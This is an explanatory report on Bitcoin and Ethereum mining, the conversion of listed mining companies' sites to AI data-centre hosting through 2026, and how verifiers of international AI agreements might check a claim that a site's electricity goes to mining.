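# Cryptocurrency mining sites, their conversion to AI hosting, and how a claimed mining use can be checked

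## Why a mining site's electricity use is ambiguous

A cryptocurrency mine is a site full of computers that earn digital coins by guessing numbers, while an AI data centre's computers build AI models or run them for users. Both kinds of site run day and night and can draw as much electricity as a small city. Since 2022, many mining companies have converted some of their sites to AI, so a building that the local utility knows as a mine may hold mining computers, AI computers, or both.

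Several researchers have proposed that states agree to limit, or at least declare, the largest AI training runs, the long computations on thousands of linked chips that produce AI models. Such an agreement needs a way to find undeclared runs, and electricity use is one possible sign of them. But an operator whose site draws 100 megawatts (MW) can say the power goes to mining bitcoin. This statement, a mining claim, may well be true, and the amount of electricity the site uses is not enough to check it.

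### How mining works

Computers around the world hold copies of Bitcoin's shared record of payments, the blockchain, so no bank has to keep the accounts. New transactions are added to it in groups called blocks. The winner of a contest gets to add the next block, under a rule called proof of work.

The contest uses a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any input into a random-looking number of set length. A small change to the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a way to work back from a desired output to an input that produces it, so miners have to guess. A miner takes a block of transactions, adds a number (the nonce) and computes the hash. If the result begins with enough zeros, the miner wins and announces the block; otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*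 (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, finding the nonce takes enormous computation, but any other user can verify it with a single try.

In binary, each additional required zero halves the chance that a guess succeeds, so a rule of *k* leading zeros takes 2^*k* guesses on average. Finding a guess that meets a 40-zero rule takes about 1.1 trillion tries, but checking it takes only one. Bitcoin's actual requirement is far stricter, and the network keeps adjusting it so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines compete. The miner who finds the block receives new coins (3.125 bitcoin a block since April 2024) plus any fees users attached to their transactions.

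In 2009 an ordinary laptop could mine Bitcoin successfully. Miners then moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which are programmable parallel chips, and from 2013 to ASICs, which are chips built for one computation. Bitcoin ASICs can only compute Bitcoin's hash, so they can't train an AI model. GPUs can both mine and train AI models, but they lost their largest mining market in September 2022, when Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using proof of work.

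*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, reports that a mine may run 10,000 to 20,000 machines and that the largest run as many as 100,000. The machines have steadily come to use fewer joules of electricity per trillion hashes, but the puzzle has generally become harder at the same time, which works against any saving.

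Mining works like a lottery with one prize every ten minutes. A site with one ten-thousandth of the world's hashrate (guesses per second) should expect to win about once in 69 days, and with bad luck it can wait more than half a year while still paying for electricity. Many miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines their hashrate and divides the rewards. Each miner sends the pool "shares", which are hashes with fewer zeros than the network requires but still too many to find without doing the work. The pool pays each miner according to how many shares it sends.

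### What a training run draws

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training the most powerful models in 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP. No single chip can do that many in a useful time, so developers link thousands of chips that continually exchange intermediate results, and keep them running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

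*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of that period, draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Running at that power for three months, they would use about 280 GWh, roughly as much as 105,000 American homes use in the same time.

Electricity data is less useful when a training run is spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to do this, for example with twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, which they judge too little to be of much use in finding a secret data centre. Looking for training runs by their power consumption therefore makes most sense for big, concentrated sites, which are the kind that a large mine resembles.

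### Looking for training runs in electricity data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes energy monitoring among ten ways to detect undeclared data centres or forbidden training runs. A government could install measuring devices or use grid data collected by its intelligence services. The paper cites a precedent from economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration when the two did not match.

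They next propose estimating the site's computation, in FLOP, from its energy use. In outline, the verifier multiplies the energy used by the share that reaches the chips, the operations a chip can perform per joule at full speed, and the fraction of full speed that the work achieves (about half is common in AI training, according to Baker and colleagues). Wasil and colleagues admit that coarse measurements of this kind may catch only large violations.

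A verifier can estimate a site's computation by multiplying its metered power draw by figures that describe the machines, but a verifier who has not seen the machines has to assume those figures. If the verifier assumes H100s, a mine drawing 130 MW appears to be running 100,000 AI chips. If the machines are Bitcoin ASICs, the correct figure is zero FLOP, because hashing uses no floating-point arithmetic. A more accurate meter would not fix this error, because the error comes from the assumption about what is plugged in.

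Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for loads that are high, continuous and flat, without the daily rise and fall of most commercial buildings. They assume 1 kilowatt a chip, a rounder figure than Scher and Thiergart's, so 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 10 MW. A utility can detect a load of that size, but it will also find many similar ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and most data centres do no AI work. They also list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines. They conclude that "load magnitude alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific".

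Smaller mining sites are even harder to identify from their electricity use. At 1 MW, the lookalikes include hotels, supermarkets and cold stores, and at 100 kW the United States alone has millions of lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that an operator who wants to defeat power monitoring can do so at a site of any size.

They suggest combining electricity records with satellite and aerial images, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual power draw, and vice versa. This is sensible for a disguised data centre, but it helps less with a mine, which is in plain view and whose appearance and consumption can both be explained by mining. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

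Many mines could confuse the search. EIA had identified 137 in the United States by early 2024 and knew the maximum electricity use of 101 of them. Their combined maximum was an estimated 10,275 MW, equal to 2.3% of the country's average power demand. (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute that total to all 137 sites, which understates the mines' average size.) The average is about 102 MW a site, not far below the power needed by Scher and Thiergart's cluster of 100,000 H100s, and the total could run 79 such clusters. Two mines at Rockdale, Texas, which may each need up to 500 MW, occupy the site of a former aluminium smelter, another large industrial user of electricity.

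These are maximum figures, and mines often run below them. EIA assumed 80% utilisation, based on what a few operators had told it, which gives about 70 terawatt-hours a year. Cambridge University's index of Bitcoin's electricity use put American mining at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 0.6% to 2.3% of national consumption. The wide range reflects how little had been measured directly. The count also predates many of the conversions to AI.

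EIA followed five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose combined output rose sharply from 2021, with a growing share of it used on site. The generation data did not show why output rose, so EIA connected the plants with mining through press articles and company reports. The data could have looked the same if the new customers had installed AI chips.

Faster measurement at the site itself is more promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulation that a meter taking two or more readings a second detects at least 96% of training runs whose chips work in step, provided the operator hides nothing. A utility's billing records contain far less frequent readings.

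### A claim with an output to check

An operator who claims to have used electricity for mining can present hashes as evidence, whereas most other claims about what a computer has been doing lack such evidence. Scher and Thiergart list proof of work among their verification methods for this reason. A hash with the required zeros is evidence that somebody made a certain number of guesses, and a stricter requirement takes more guesses to meet. They conclude that the method could confirm that computers declared as mining are mining, and rate it highly feasible within a year.

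Baker and colleagues reach the same view and call the method "analytic output verification". For some uses of computing, a verifier can examine the output and establish "quickly and with near-certainty" that it is authentic, without repeating the computation. Their leading example is cryptocurrency mining.

A single share, meaning a hash that meets a set difficulty target, is weak evidence of how much work a miner did, because a lucky miner may find one early. Over many shares, the luck averages out. The relative uncertainty is about one divided by the square root of the number of shares, so 10,000 shares of equal difficulty are enough to estimate the work behind them to within about 1%.

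A hash is easier to check than an AI training run, because checking it takes one computation and reveals no trade secret. To verify a declared training run, Scher and Thiergart would have the developer hand over the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at various stages, so that a verifier can re-run short segments and see whether the results match. This has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, and they expect it to take one to five years to develop.

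Still, Baker and colleagues class the method as a supplement to their main layers of verification. This makes sense because a valid hash shows with near-certainty that machines somewhere did the work, but it doesn't reliably show which building they were in or how much electricity they used.

Nobody routinely does even the easy part of the check for each site. EIA compiled its list from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining firms' replies to members of Congress. Power draw was often missing or unclear, and EIA had both location and capacity for only 52 of the 137 sites. In early 2024 it planned a compulsory monthly survey of miners' electricity consumption, to run from February to July, but then discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service was still reprinting the map of those 52 sites in April 2026, with a warning that it is not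 a complete inventory. Two bills then before Congress, the Clean Cloud Act and the Data Center Transparency Act, deal with collecting data from mines and data centres.

A list of self-declared mines is a reasonable start for estimating total demand on the grid, but it is nearly useless for checking whether a particular declaration is true, because much of it relies on what the operators said.

### Three questions inside one claim

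"This site mines" sounds like a single statement, but a verifier has to take it apart.

Valid hashes, or coins that can be traced to a company as mining rewards, are strong evidence that the company mines. But they don't show that a particular site is used for mining, because a company with five sites could produce all of that evidence from one of them.

To check whether a particular site is mining, a verifier needs evidence that ties the hashes to machines in that building. Neither company accounts nor the blockchain can provide this on its own. EIA notes that operators often stack the machines in containers and ship them to wherever electricity is cheaper, so an answer that was right last year may be wrong now.

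Anyone looking for training runs needs to know whether mining uses all of a site's power. A site that draws 500 MW and spends nine-tenths of it on mining would have 50 MW left, enough to run about 38,000 H100s at Scher and Thiergart's rate. That is well above the "thousands of AI chips" at which Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use begins. Photographs of mining machines at such a site would still be genuine, and so would its pool records.

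An operator that mines may not do so at every site, and a site that mines may use only part of its power for mining. Much of the evidence that is easiest to get is about the operator, while the verifier is worried about how the last few tens of megawatts in one building are used.

Scher and Thiergart describe a general method called compute accounting, in which a verifier adds up the uses it has confirmed, compares the sum with everything the site could have done, and checks whether enough is left over for a violation. When the method is applied to a mine's electricity, the remainder is the site's unexplained power. They also describe a related check, power accounting, which compares a data centre's actual draw with the draw expected from the number and type of its chips. They warn that this check becomes difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other kinds. A mine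 that has rented some of its halls to an AI company is likely to have both problems.

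## How mining companies moved into AI hosting after 2022

In 2022 few mines rented part of their site to an AI company. By late 2026 most of the large miners listed on North American stock exchanges had an AI tenant, were building halls for one or were looking for one. Some of these companies owned GPUs that had lost their main use. The Bitcoin miners mostly owned chips that are useless for AI, but they also had large sites with working grid connections, which AI companies were short of.

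### GPUs with nothing to mine

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in an event called the Merge. Under proof of stake, the right to add a block goes to someone who has locked up coins as a deposit and can lose them by cheating. This involves no guessing, so GPUs that had mined Ethereum stopped earning anything from it that day. Their owners could mine smaller coins, which paid far less, sell the chips, or rent them out for other computing. Renting soon looked much better because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

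The move to AI had started before the Merge. *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025) dates large miners' first steps to around 2020, and some GPU miners were already renting out their chips for research or image rendering.

CoreWeave was one of the early mining companies to move into AI hosting. It started in 2017 as an Ethereum miner and was renting out GPUs well before the Merge ended Ethereum mining, so it already had customers when the mining stopped. It then bought huge numbers of newer AI chips and grew into one of the largest GPU cloud companies. In 2024 it also began renting halls from Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, and it is now that company's main tenant.

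HIVE, a Canadian company that had mined Ethereum in Sweden and Iceland, kept mining bitcoin with ASICs and began renting out its GPUs. In 2023 it dropped the word "Blockchain" from its name. Hut 8, another Canadian miner, had bought several ordinary data centres early in 2022 and offered its former Ethereum GPUs to AI and rendering customers, but that business stayed small. Hut 8 (2026) reported selling its traditional cloud business in its results for the third quarter of 2026, although the buyer's machines remain in Hut 8's Canadian data centres. The company's AI plans now depend on two large new campuses, and it has followed the Bitcoin miners into leasing out buildings and power.

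### Why mining became less attractive

Bitcoin still relied on mining after the Merge, but the number of new coins in each block halves roughly every four years. The halving of April 2024 cut it from 6.25 to 3.125, so the world's miners now share about 450 new coins a day instead of 900. Unless the price of bitcoin doubles or many competitors switch off their machines, each machine earns about half of what it did, while the mine's electricity bill stays the same.

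Miners track their earnings by hashprice, the expected revenue per unit of hashrate per day. Ignoring transaction fees, hashprice is the number of new coins that day times the coin price, divided by the world's hashrate. It can be calculated for IREN, a miner with sites in Texas and Canada, from figures in The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026). From July to September 2025, IREN earned $233 million with an average of 45.3 EH/s, or about $56,000 a day per EH/s. In the same months of 2026, it earned $28 million with 8.8 EH/s, or about $35,000 a day per EH/s.

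Mining machines that use 20 joules per trillion hashes draw 20 MW for each EH/s. At $35,000 a day per EH/s, a mine running them takes in about $73 for every megawatt-hour it buys, down from about $117 a year earlier. At the lower figure, a mine that pays $40 for a megawatt-hour has about $33 left for staff, repairs and new machines, while one that pays $70 has about $3.

Riot Platforms, a large miner in Texas, reported spending $39,265 to mine each bitcoin in the third quarter of 2026, before depreciation, when the average price was $70,855 (Riot Platforms, 2026). It also earned $24.7 million in credits, or about $15,000 per coin mined, for curtailment, which means cutting its power use when electricity was expensive or in short supply. The reported cost probably already subtracts these credits, in which case each coin would have cost about $54,000 without them. Leaving out depreciation also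 understates the cost of mining, because miners have to keep replacing their machines.

Costs elsewhere were similar. American Bitcoin, a mining company that Hut 8 controls, spent about $42,100 per coin in the same quarter, up about 15% from the quarter before, according to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026). The price of the coin fell from $83,554 at the end of September to $61,828 on 19 November, and it is hard to borrow billions of dollars against such volatile income.

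### What a megawatt earns

TeraWulf has mined bitcoin and hosted AI chips at Lake Mariner in New York, so revenue from the two uses can be roughly compared. TeraWulf (2025) reported 245 MW of active mining capacity there at the end of September 2025. Mining brought in $43.4 million that quarter, or about $0.7 million a year per megawatt. A year later, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026), TeraWulf had 102 MW of leased capacity at the site and $63 million in quarterly lease revenue, or about $2.5 million a year per megawatt.

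The comparison is a bit unfair to mining because the two power figures measure different things. The 245 MW is what the machines could draw, and they may have drawn less. The 102 MW is "critical IT capacity", which counts the computers but not their cooling. This difference can confuse anyone adding up a site's power from company announcements. TeraWulf's lease with Core42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, was 72.5 MW in the 2025 release, but TeraWulf (2026) put it at 60 MW of critical IT capacity in its annual results. The bitcoin price skews the comparison in mining's favor. It was far higher in the 2025 quarter than in the 2026 one, so the same mine would have earned much less a year later.

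Other leases pay somewhat less than TeraWulf's but more than mining. Core Scientific (2026) was billing customers for 485 MW at the end of September 2026, worth over $700 million a year, or about $1.4 million a megawatt. Cipher Mining's lease with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, averages about $1.2 million a megawatt a year. At the hashprice of late 2026, mining with the 20-joule machines above brings in about $0.64 million a megawatt a year. The miner has to spend $0.35 million of that on electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour, whereas in Riot's latest lease the tenant pays for the power.

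The biggest revenue figures come from GPU cloud, where the company buys the AI chips and rents them out. In its results for the year to June 2026, IREN (2026) reported recent three-year contracts worth more than $20 million a year per megawatt of computers. Most of the gap between $2 million and $20 million is payment for the chips, which IREN has to buy and which lose value as newer ones appear. Asianet Newsable's *CIFR Stock Drops After Q3 Revenue Miss* reports that Cipher's chief executive, Tyler Page, gave the greater risk and debt as a reason to stay out of GPU cloud, even though the revenue can be larger.

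Existing mining sheds can't host the densest AI equipment. Most mines lack backup power and many lack ordinary server racks, so the hall usually needs rebuilding or replacing. TeraWulf expects to spend $8–10 million per megawatt of critical IT capacity. At $2.5 million per megawatt in annual rent, that equals three to four years of rent, so the companies want leases of ten to twenty years and tenants that lenders trust.

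### The value of an existing grid connection

According to Smolaks, mining sites appeal to AI companies, even though the halls need rebuilding, because miners had chosen them for cheap and plentiful electricity, while most data centre developers also cared about being near customers or network hubs. The miners also already held land zoned for industry and were used to moving fast and taking risks.

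A new power connection takes years. In November 2025, Cipher Mining (2025) had signed an agreement for a one-gigawatt connection at a new site in West Texas and expected power there in 2028. TeraWulf expects the second half of a planned one-gigawatt supply in Kentucky in 2029. Riot's mine in Rockdale, Texas, is already connected, so the wait there is for the building. In August 2026, Riot Platforms (2026) announced a lease for 191 MW at the site, and it plans to hand over the first 96 MW in December 2027.

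The rent in Riot's lease at Corsicana, also in Texas, is close to a price for the grid connection alone. Riot supplies the land, the high-voltage equipment and "powered pads" (prepared ground with an electricity supply), but no building. The tenant brings and runs its own modular data centre. Riot expects an average of about $1.8 billion a year, or nearly $2 million for each of the site's 910 MW, and the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the power. Some of the rent is a return on Riot's money, because Riot will spend about $2 million a megawatt on site works and equipment and later repay the tenant another $4 million a megawatt. Even so, the rent is roughly three times what the same power would bring in from mining.

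Companies can also buy sites that already have power. Hut 8 has agreed to pay up to $180 million for two in West Texas with up to 230 MW combined, once final approvals come through. That is less than $0.8 million a megawatt, or under half a year's rent at Corsicana's rate. The buyer still has to convert the sites before an AI company will lease them.

### From mining to hosting, company by company

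Core Scientific signed its first hosting agreement with CoreWeave in March 2024, soon after coming out of bankruptcy, and a much larger one that June. *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges* (Ng, 2026) describes how its mining plans then changed. In June 2024 the company presented AI as an addition to mining and stressed that it would preserve its mining capacity. By December 2025 it reportedly planned to wind down mining by 2028. It wrote off $266.5 million of mining assets in the first quarter of 2026. Mining brought in only 7.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and in November its finance chief said the exit would be complete by the end of the year.

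The end date moved forward by about two years within eleven months. A verifier who relied on the company's plans from the previous winter would have been wrong about how it was using much of its power. The company, which has eleven facilities in seven states, was still "in the process of repurposing" its remaining mines when it published those results.

IREN has gone furthest in swapping machines inside existing halls. It aims to substantially finish the move by 31 December 2026, with negligible mining continuing through 2027. In May 2026 IREN (2026) announced a $3.4 billion contract to run AI chips for Nvidia in 60 MW of existing data centres at Childress, Texas. It is also building four liquid-cooled halls of 50 MW each at Childress for Microsoft, the first of which is in service. IREN's schedule has slipped too. Kollmann, in *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*, quotes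 its co-chief executive as moving a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 after a customer asked for a design change.

TeraWulf is replacing part of the mine at Lake Mariner with purpose-built halls for Core42 and for Fluidstack, an AI cloud company whose rent Google partly guarantees. Mining continues beside them, and mixed sites like this are difficult to assess with power accounting. TeraWulf's largest contract, a lease with Anthropic worth about $19 billion, is for a separate campus in Kentucky. The company's results dated 5 August list the lease among events after the end of June (TeraWulf, 2026).

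Cipher, now called Cipher Digital, is at an earlier stage. It received its first rent only in the third quarter of 2026, and mining still made up 78% of its revenue. In late 2025 it had told investors that it would deliver 300 MW to Amazon in two phases, starting in July 2026 and ending in the fourth quarter. According to *Cipher Digital Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, it delivered 18 MW in August. All its sites are in Texas, where, according to the article, the newly elected governor wants to pause construction of new data centres.

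Riot has leased out more power than any of the other companies, but it is also mining more bitcoin than before. It produced 1,637 bitcoin in the third quarter of 2026, up 16% on a year earlier. Over nine months it sold 20,264 bitcoin from its reserves, mainly to pay for data centres. Rockdale, one of the two mines on the old smelter site, now has 25 MW of data centre capacity leased to the chip designer AMD and another 25 MW under construction.

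According to MarketBeat's *Bitfarms Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms, shut down its American mines in the second quarter of 2026, before it had signed any AI leases, and still had none by November. Slow environmental permitting in Pennsylvania has delayed the company, and it has dropped its goal of signing three leases by the end of the year. Its two sites in the state have 460 MW of secured power between them but no tenant yet.

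The table gives the main contracts as they stood in November 2026. Core Scientific's entries also draw on two earlier releases. In early 2026 the company expected to deliver about 590 MW to CoreWeave by early 2027. In July, Core Scientific (2026) announced the agreements with AMD and a total of over $24 billion in contracts. Subtracting the AMD agreements from that total leaves about $10 billion for CoreWeave. Most of the megawatt figures count only the power for the computers.

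| Company and site | Tenant | MW | Contract value | Date agreed or announced | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, several sites | CoreWeave | 590 | about $10bn | from March 2024 | 485 MW billing, the rest being commissioned |
| Core Scientific, five sites | AMD | 530 | over $14bn | by July 2026 | under construction |
| IREN, Childress | Microsoft | 200 | $9.7bn | November 2025 | first 50 MW in service |
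| IREN, Childress | Nvidia | 60 | $3.4bn | May 2026 | due to start early 2027 |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Core42 and Fluidstack | 440 | about $7.8bn | Fluidstack: August 2025 | 102 MW earning rent, 336 MW under construction |
| TeraWulf, Justified | Anthropic | 401 | about $19bn | July or August 2026 | first phases due late 2027 |
| Cipher, Black Pearl | Amazon Web Services | 300 | about $5.5bn | November 2025 | 18 MW delivered in August 2026 |
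| Cipher, Barber Lake | Fluidstack | 300 | about $9.1bn | 2025, later extended | first halls due by end of 2026 |
| Riot, Rockdale | AMD | 50 | about $0.7bn | January 2026 | 25 MW delivered |
| Riot, Rockdale | unnamed AI lab | 191 | $9.1bn | August 2026 | first 96 MW due December 2027 |
| Riot, Corsicana | same unnamed AI lab | 910 | about $28bn | November 2026 | first 400 MW due September 2027 |
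| Hut 8, Beacon Point | unnamed | 704 | about $19.6bn | second half leased in Q3 2026 | first hall due Q3 2027 |
| Keel, three sites | none | none | none | none | one site under construction, two awaiting permits |

These contracts add up to about 4,700 MW, but the companies had delivered only about 680 MW of it, so the total mostly reflects capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. Some of the projects, including TeraWulf's Kentucky lease and Hut 8's Beacon Point, are new construction rather than conversions of existing mines.

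### The fall in the listed miners' hashrate

The conversions have reduced Bitcoin mining by listed companies. Their combined realised hashrate, which measures the guesses their machines actually made per second, fell 13%, from 368.3 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025 to 319 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026. If the machines used 20 joules per trillion hashes, that drop would correspond to about 1,000 MW no longer used for mining.

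IREN probably accounts for a large part of the group's decline. Its mining revenue fell from about $167 million to $66.7 million between those two quarters. If each EH/s earned about as much in the spring of 2026 as in the summer, $66.7 million corresponds to about 21 EH/s. IREN had averaged 45.3 EH/s in the summer of 2025, and if it was still near that level at the end of the year, it lost about 24 EH/s, half of the group's decline. This is a rough estimate, since hashprice (the revenue earned per unit of computing power) changes from month to month. There is little doubt about the cause, because IREN told investors that it was removing mining machines before installing GPUs.

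Other companies' figures also suggest that the move to AI likely explains most of the decline. Core Scientific had nearly 50% fewer mining machines online at the end of September than at the end of 2025, and some of the missing machines must have gone offline by June. Keel's American shutdown came in the second quarter. TeraWulf's mining revenue fell from $26.1 million to about $13 million, partly because the price of bitcoin was lower.

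The move to AI hosting can't explain all of the fall in hashrate, and the causes are hard to separate. When Core Scientific wrote off its mining assets, it blamed weaker bitcoin prices, a historically low hashprice and the falling resale value of mining machines. A low bitcoin price makes some machines unprofitable to run even where no AI company wants the space, and it also makes miners more willing to sign a lease. Realised hashrate also drops when a site loses power or an operator curtails, and recovers when the machines restart. Curtailing can be lucrative, and Riot received $24.7 million in credits for it in one summer quarter. A fall in a company's hashrate is therefore not enough to show that GPUs have taken up the power.

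The world's other miners seem to have kept going. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the hashprice calculated from IREN's figures and the average bitcoin price reported by Riot both fell by 38%. Hashprice is the value of the day's coins divided by the world's hashrate, so total hashrate must have been about the same in both periods, at roughly 920 EH/s if fees are ignored. If the listed companies were doing less of the hashing, others must have made up the difference. Some of that mining has probably moved to private or foreign operators, about which much less is public.

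### What the companies disclose

The conversions in the table are very public. Companies listed in the United States have to tell investors about contracts and write-offs that matter to their business, and they have a strong incentive to publicize a $9 billion lease. Their announcements usually give the site, the megawatts and a delivery schedule. Banks, builders and guarantors are further sources of evidence. For example, TeraWulf has named Google as a backer of the financing for Anthropic's campus and Fluor as its builder. A verifier can use all this to work out how much of a site's electricity should be going to declared hosting.

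The tenant's name is less dependable. Riot calls its largest customer only "a leading Frontier AI Lab", and that customer has leased 1,101 of the 1,151 MW Riot has contracted. Hut 8 doesn't name the company that has leased all of Beacon Point in its results. Unnamed tenants hold nearly two-fifths of the megawatts in the table. Even a named tenant may not be the company that will use the chips. Cipher names Fluidstack as the tenant at Barber Lake in its quarterly filing, but Asianet Newsable describes the same lease as an agreement with "a top AI lab", presumably Fluidstack's customer.

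A company's description of itself can also make its move from mining to AI look more complete than it is. Smolaks recounts that Applied Digital, which hosted other firms' mining machines in North Dakota, removed every mention of cryptocurrency from its website in 2024 while it still had more than 100 MW of mining. Protos (2026), a news site that covers cryptocurrency, found that the company's annual filing of July 2026 still included the mining business, which had a single customer.

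A private company usually doesn't have to disclose any of this. It doesn't publish quarterly results, and EIA has dropped its compulsory survey of miners. Foreign companies listed in New York must still report to American investors, though often less frequently than domestic ones. What other companies disclose depends on local law and on what they choose to say. A private miner could replace its ASICs with AI chips without announcing it, and its site would remain on a list of mines until someone checked.

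Information about a private operator's site sometimes becomes public by chance. Hut 8 is buying two West Texas sites from affiliates of Poolin, a private company known for its mining pool. Hut 8 disclosed the sites' combined capacity and price in its results because the sellers are in bankruptcy and Hut 8 is publicly listed.

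## What changes inside a site when AI chips replace mining machines

A mining company that converts a site to AI can keep the land, the substation and sometimes the buildings, but it has to replace its Bitcoin machines with different computers and install the cooling and cabling those computers need. Some of this work is visible from the air, and nearly all of it is obvious to someone inside the hall.

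### Why a Bitcoin ASIC cannot train a model

Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, scrambles its input in 64 rounds, each of which adds, shifts and combines whole numbers in a fixed order. Miners apply the function twice to a block's 80-byte header. A Bitcoin ASIC contains many copies of a circuit that does this, and each copy tries one nonce after another and reports any result that meets the target. The order of the steps is built into the wiring, so nobody can load a different program onto these circuits.

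Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of decimal numbers and adding up the products. SHA-256 involves no multiplication, so a mining chip's hash circuits have no multipliers and cannot handle decimals. Each mining machine also contains a small ordinary processor, which fetches work from the pool and controls the fans, but it is far too slow to be useful for training.

Memory is another obstacle. A hash circuit only has to hold the block header and some intermediate values, a few hundred bytes in total. Training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers commonly takes about 16 bytes for each number and the running records that go with it, or 1.6 terabytes altogether. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 20 of them are needed to hold that much data.

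Chips that work together on a model have to exchange results at every step. Nvidia's standard H100 server has a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each of its eight chips, plus faster links inside the box. Mining machines don't need to communicate with each other. Each one receives a short work assignment from its pool and occasionally sends back a share, so an ordinary internet connection can serve a great many of them.

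A GPU can do both jobs because it is programmable. Its thousands of small arithmetic units follow instructions and can carry out both the whole-number steps of a hash and decimal multiplication. It also has gigabytes of fast memory, which Ethereum's mining function used heavily. But this flexibility makes GPUs inefficient at Bitcoin mining. They use more than a thousand times as much electricity per hash as a modern ASIC, so nobody can mine bitcoin profitably with them.

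A GPU that mined Ethereum may not be much use for a large training run. Many miners bought gaming cards with modest memory and plugged them in through slow connections, since each card worked alone. These cards are better suited to image rendering and small AI jobs.

A verifier therefore learns more from finding an ASIC than from finding a GPU. An ASIC drawing 3.5 kilowatts can't be using that power to train a model, whatever the operator claims, while a GPU drawing the same power could be mining or training.

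### A mining hall and an AI hall compared

According to Smolaks, mines run basic machines at nearly full capacity around the clock, and operators generally treat the hardware as disposable. Electricity is almost the only running cost. Some mines keep their machines outdoors, with little more than shelter from the rain. If the power fails, the miner loses the coins it would have earned until the power returns. An outage during an AI training run destroys the work done since the developer last saved the model and leaves thousands of costly chips idle.

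The costs in the table come partly from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the non-profit research institute estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of AI data centres. The mining machine is Bitmain's Antminer S21, a common model from 2024 that makes 200 trillion guesses a second.

| | Mining hall | AI hall | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | Often no racks; about 3.5 kW per machine on open shelves | About 40 kW with air-cooled H100 servers; 130 kW or more with current liquid-cooled racks | Hardware specifications, 2022–2024; Smolaks, 2025 |
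| Cooling | Usually fans and outside air; sometimes baths of fluid | Chilled air, or liquid piped to the chips, with large cooling units outdoors | Smolaks, 2025; Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Network cabling | One ordinary cable per machine | A fast connection for every chip, often optical | Hardware specifications, 2022–2024 |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and rows of generators | Smolaks, 2025; Epoch AI, 2026 |
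| Floor loading | About 15 kg per machine | Well over a tonne for a full liquid-cooled rack | Hardware specifications, 2024 |
| Staffing | A small crew that replaces failed machines | Specialists in cooling, power and networks, available day and night | General industry practice |
| Cost per megawatt | Under $0.8 million for a site with power | About $12 million for the facility and $26 million for the computers | Hut 8's purchase in Texas, 2026; Epoch AI, 2026 |

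The staffing row has the weakest evidence, because operators rarely publish how many people work in each hall. The cost row compares the price of existing sites with the cost of building new ones, so the gap it shows is somewhat too large.

Whether a mining hall can take GPUs depends partly on how much heat each rack gives off. A rack of four air-cooled H100 servers gives off about as much heat as eleven Antminers. A building that already moves enough air for rows of mining machines may be able to cool such a rack, although the servers need cleaner air and a steadier temperature. A 130 kW rack gives off as much heat as 37 Antminers in the space of a large wardrobe. Cooling it with air isn't practical, so the operator has to pipe liquid to the chips and carry the heat outdoors.

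Applied Digital's first AI building at Ellendale, North Dakota, shows what a customer may want. Smolaks describes a 100 MW hall designed for racks of more than 300 kW, with two utility feeds and spare cooling equipment. It also stores 360,000 gallons of chilled water to keep the chips cool if the power fails. Nvidia plans to ship racks that draw more than 500 kW by the end of 2027, which will make old mining halls even less suitable for the newest chips.

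Some conversions are cheaper. Loadline (2026), an anonymous research page about Riot, gives $3.6 million a megawatt for the first retrofit at Rockdale, against $9–11 million for a new building or a deeper conversion. It notes that the two figures may not cover the same work, so the saving may be smaller than it looks. Even the low figure implies a lot of new equipment, which a verifier with access to the inside should easily see.

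### IREN's retrofits and new halls

IREN has both kinds of project. The company described an "ASIC to GPU swap out program" at Prince George, British Columbia, on its November 2025 results call, according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 IREN Ltd Earnings Call*. It expected to extend the program soon to Mackenzie and Canal Flats, two other mines in the province. The 60 MW that IREN is preparing for Nvidia at Childress, Texas, also uses existing halls and air-cooled chips.

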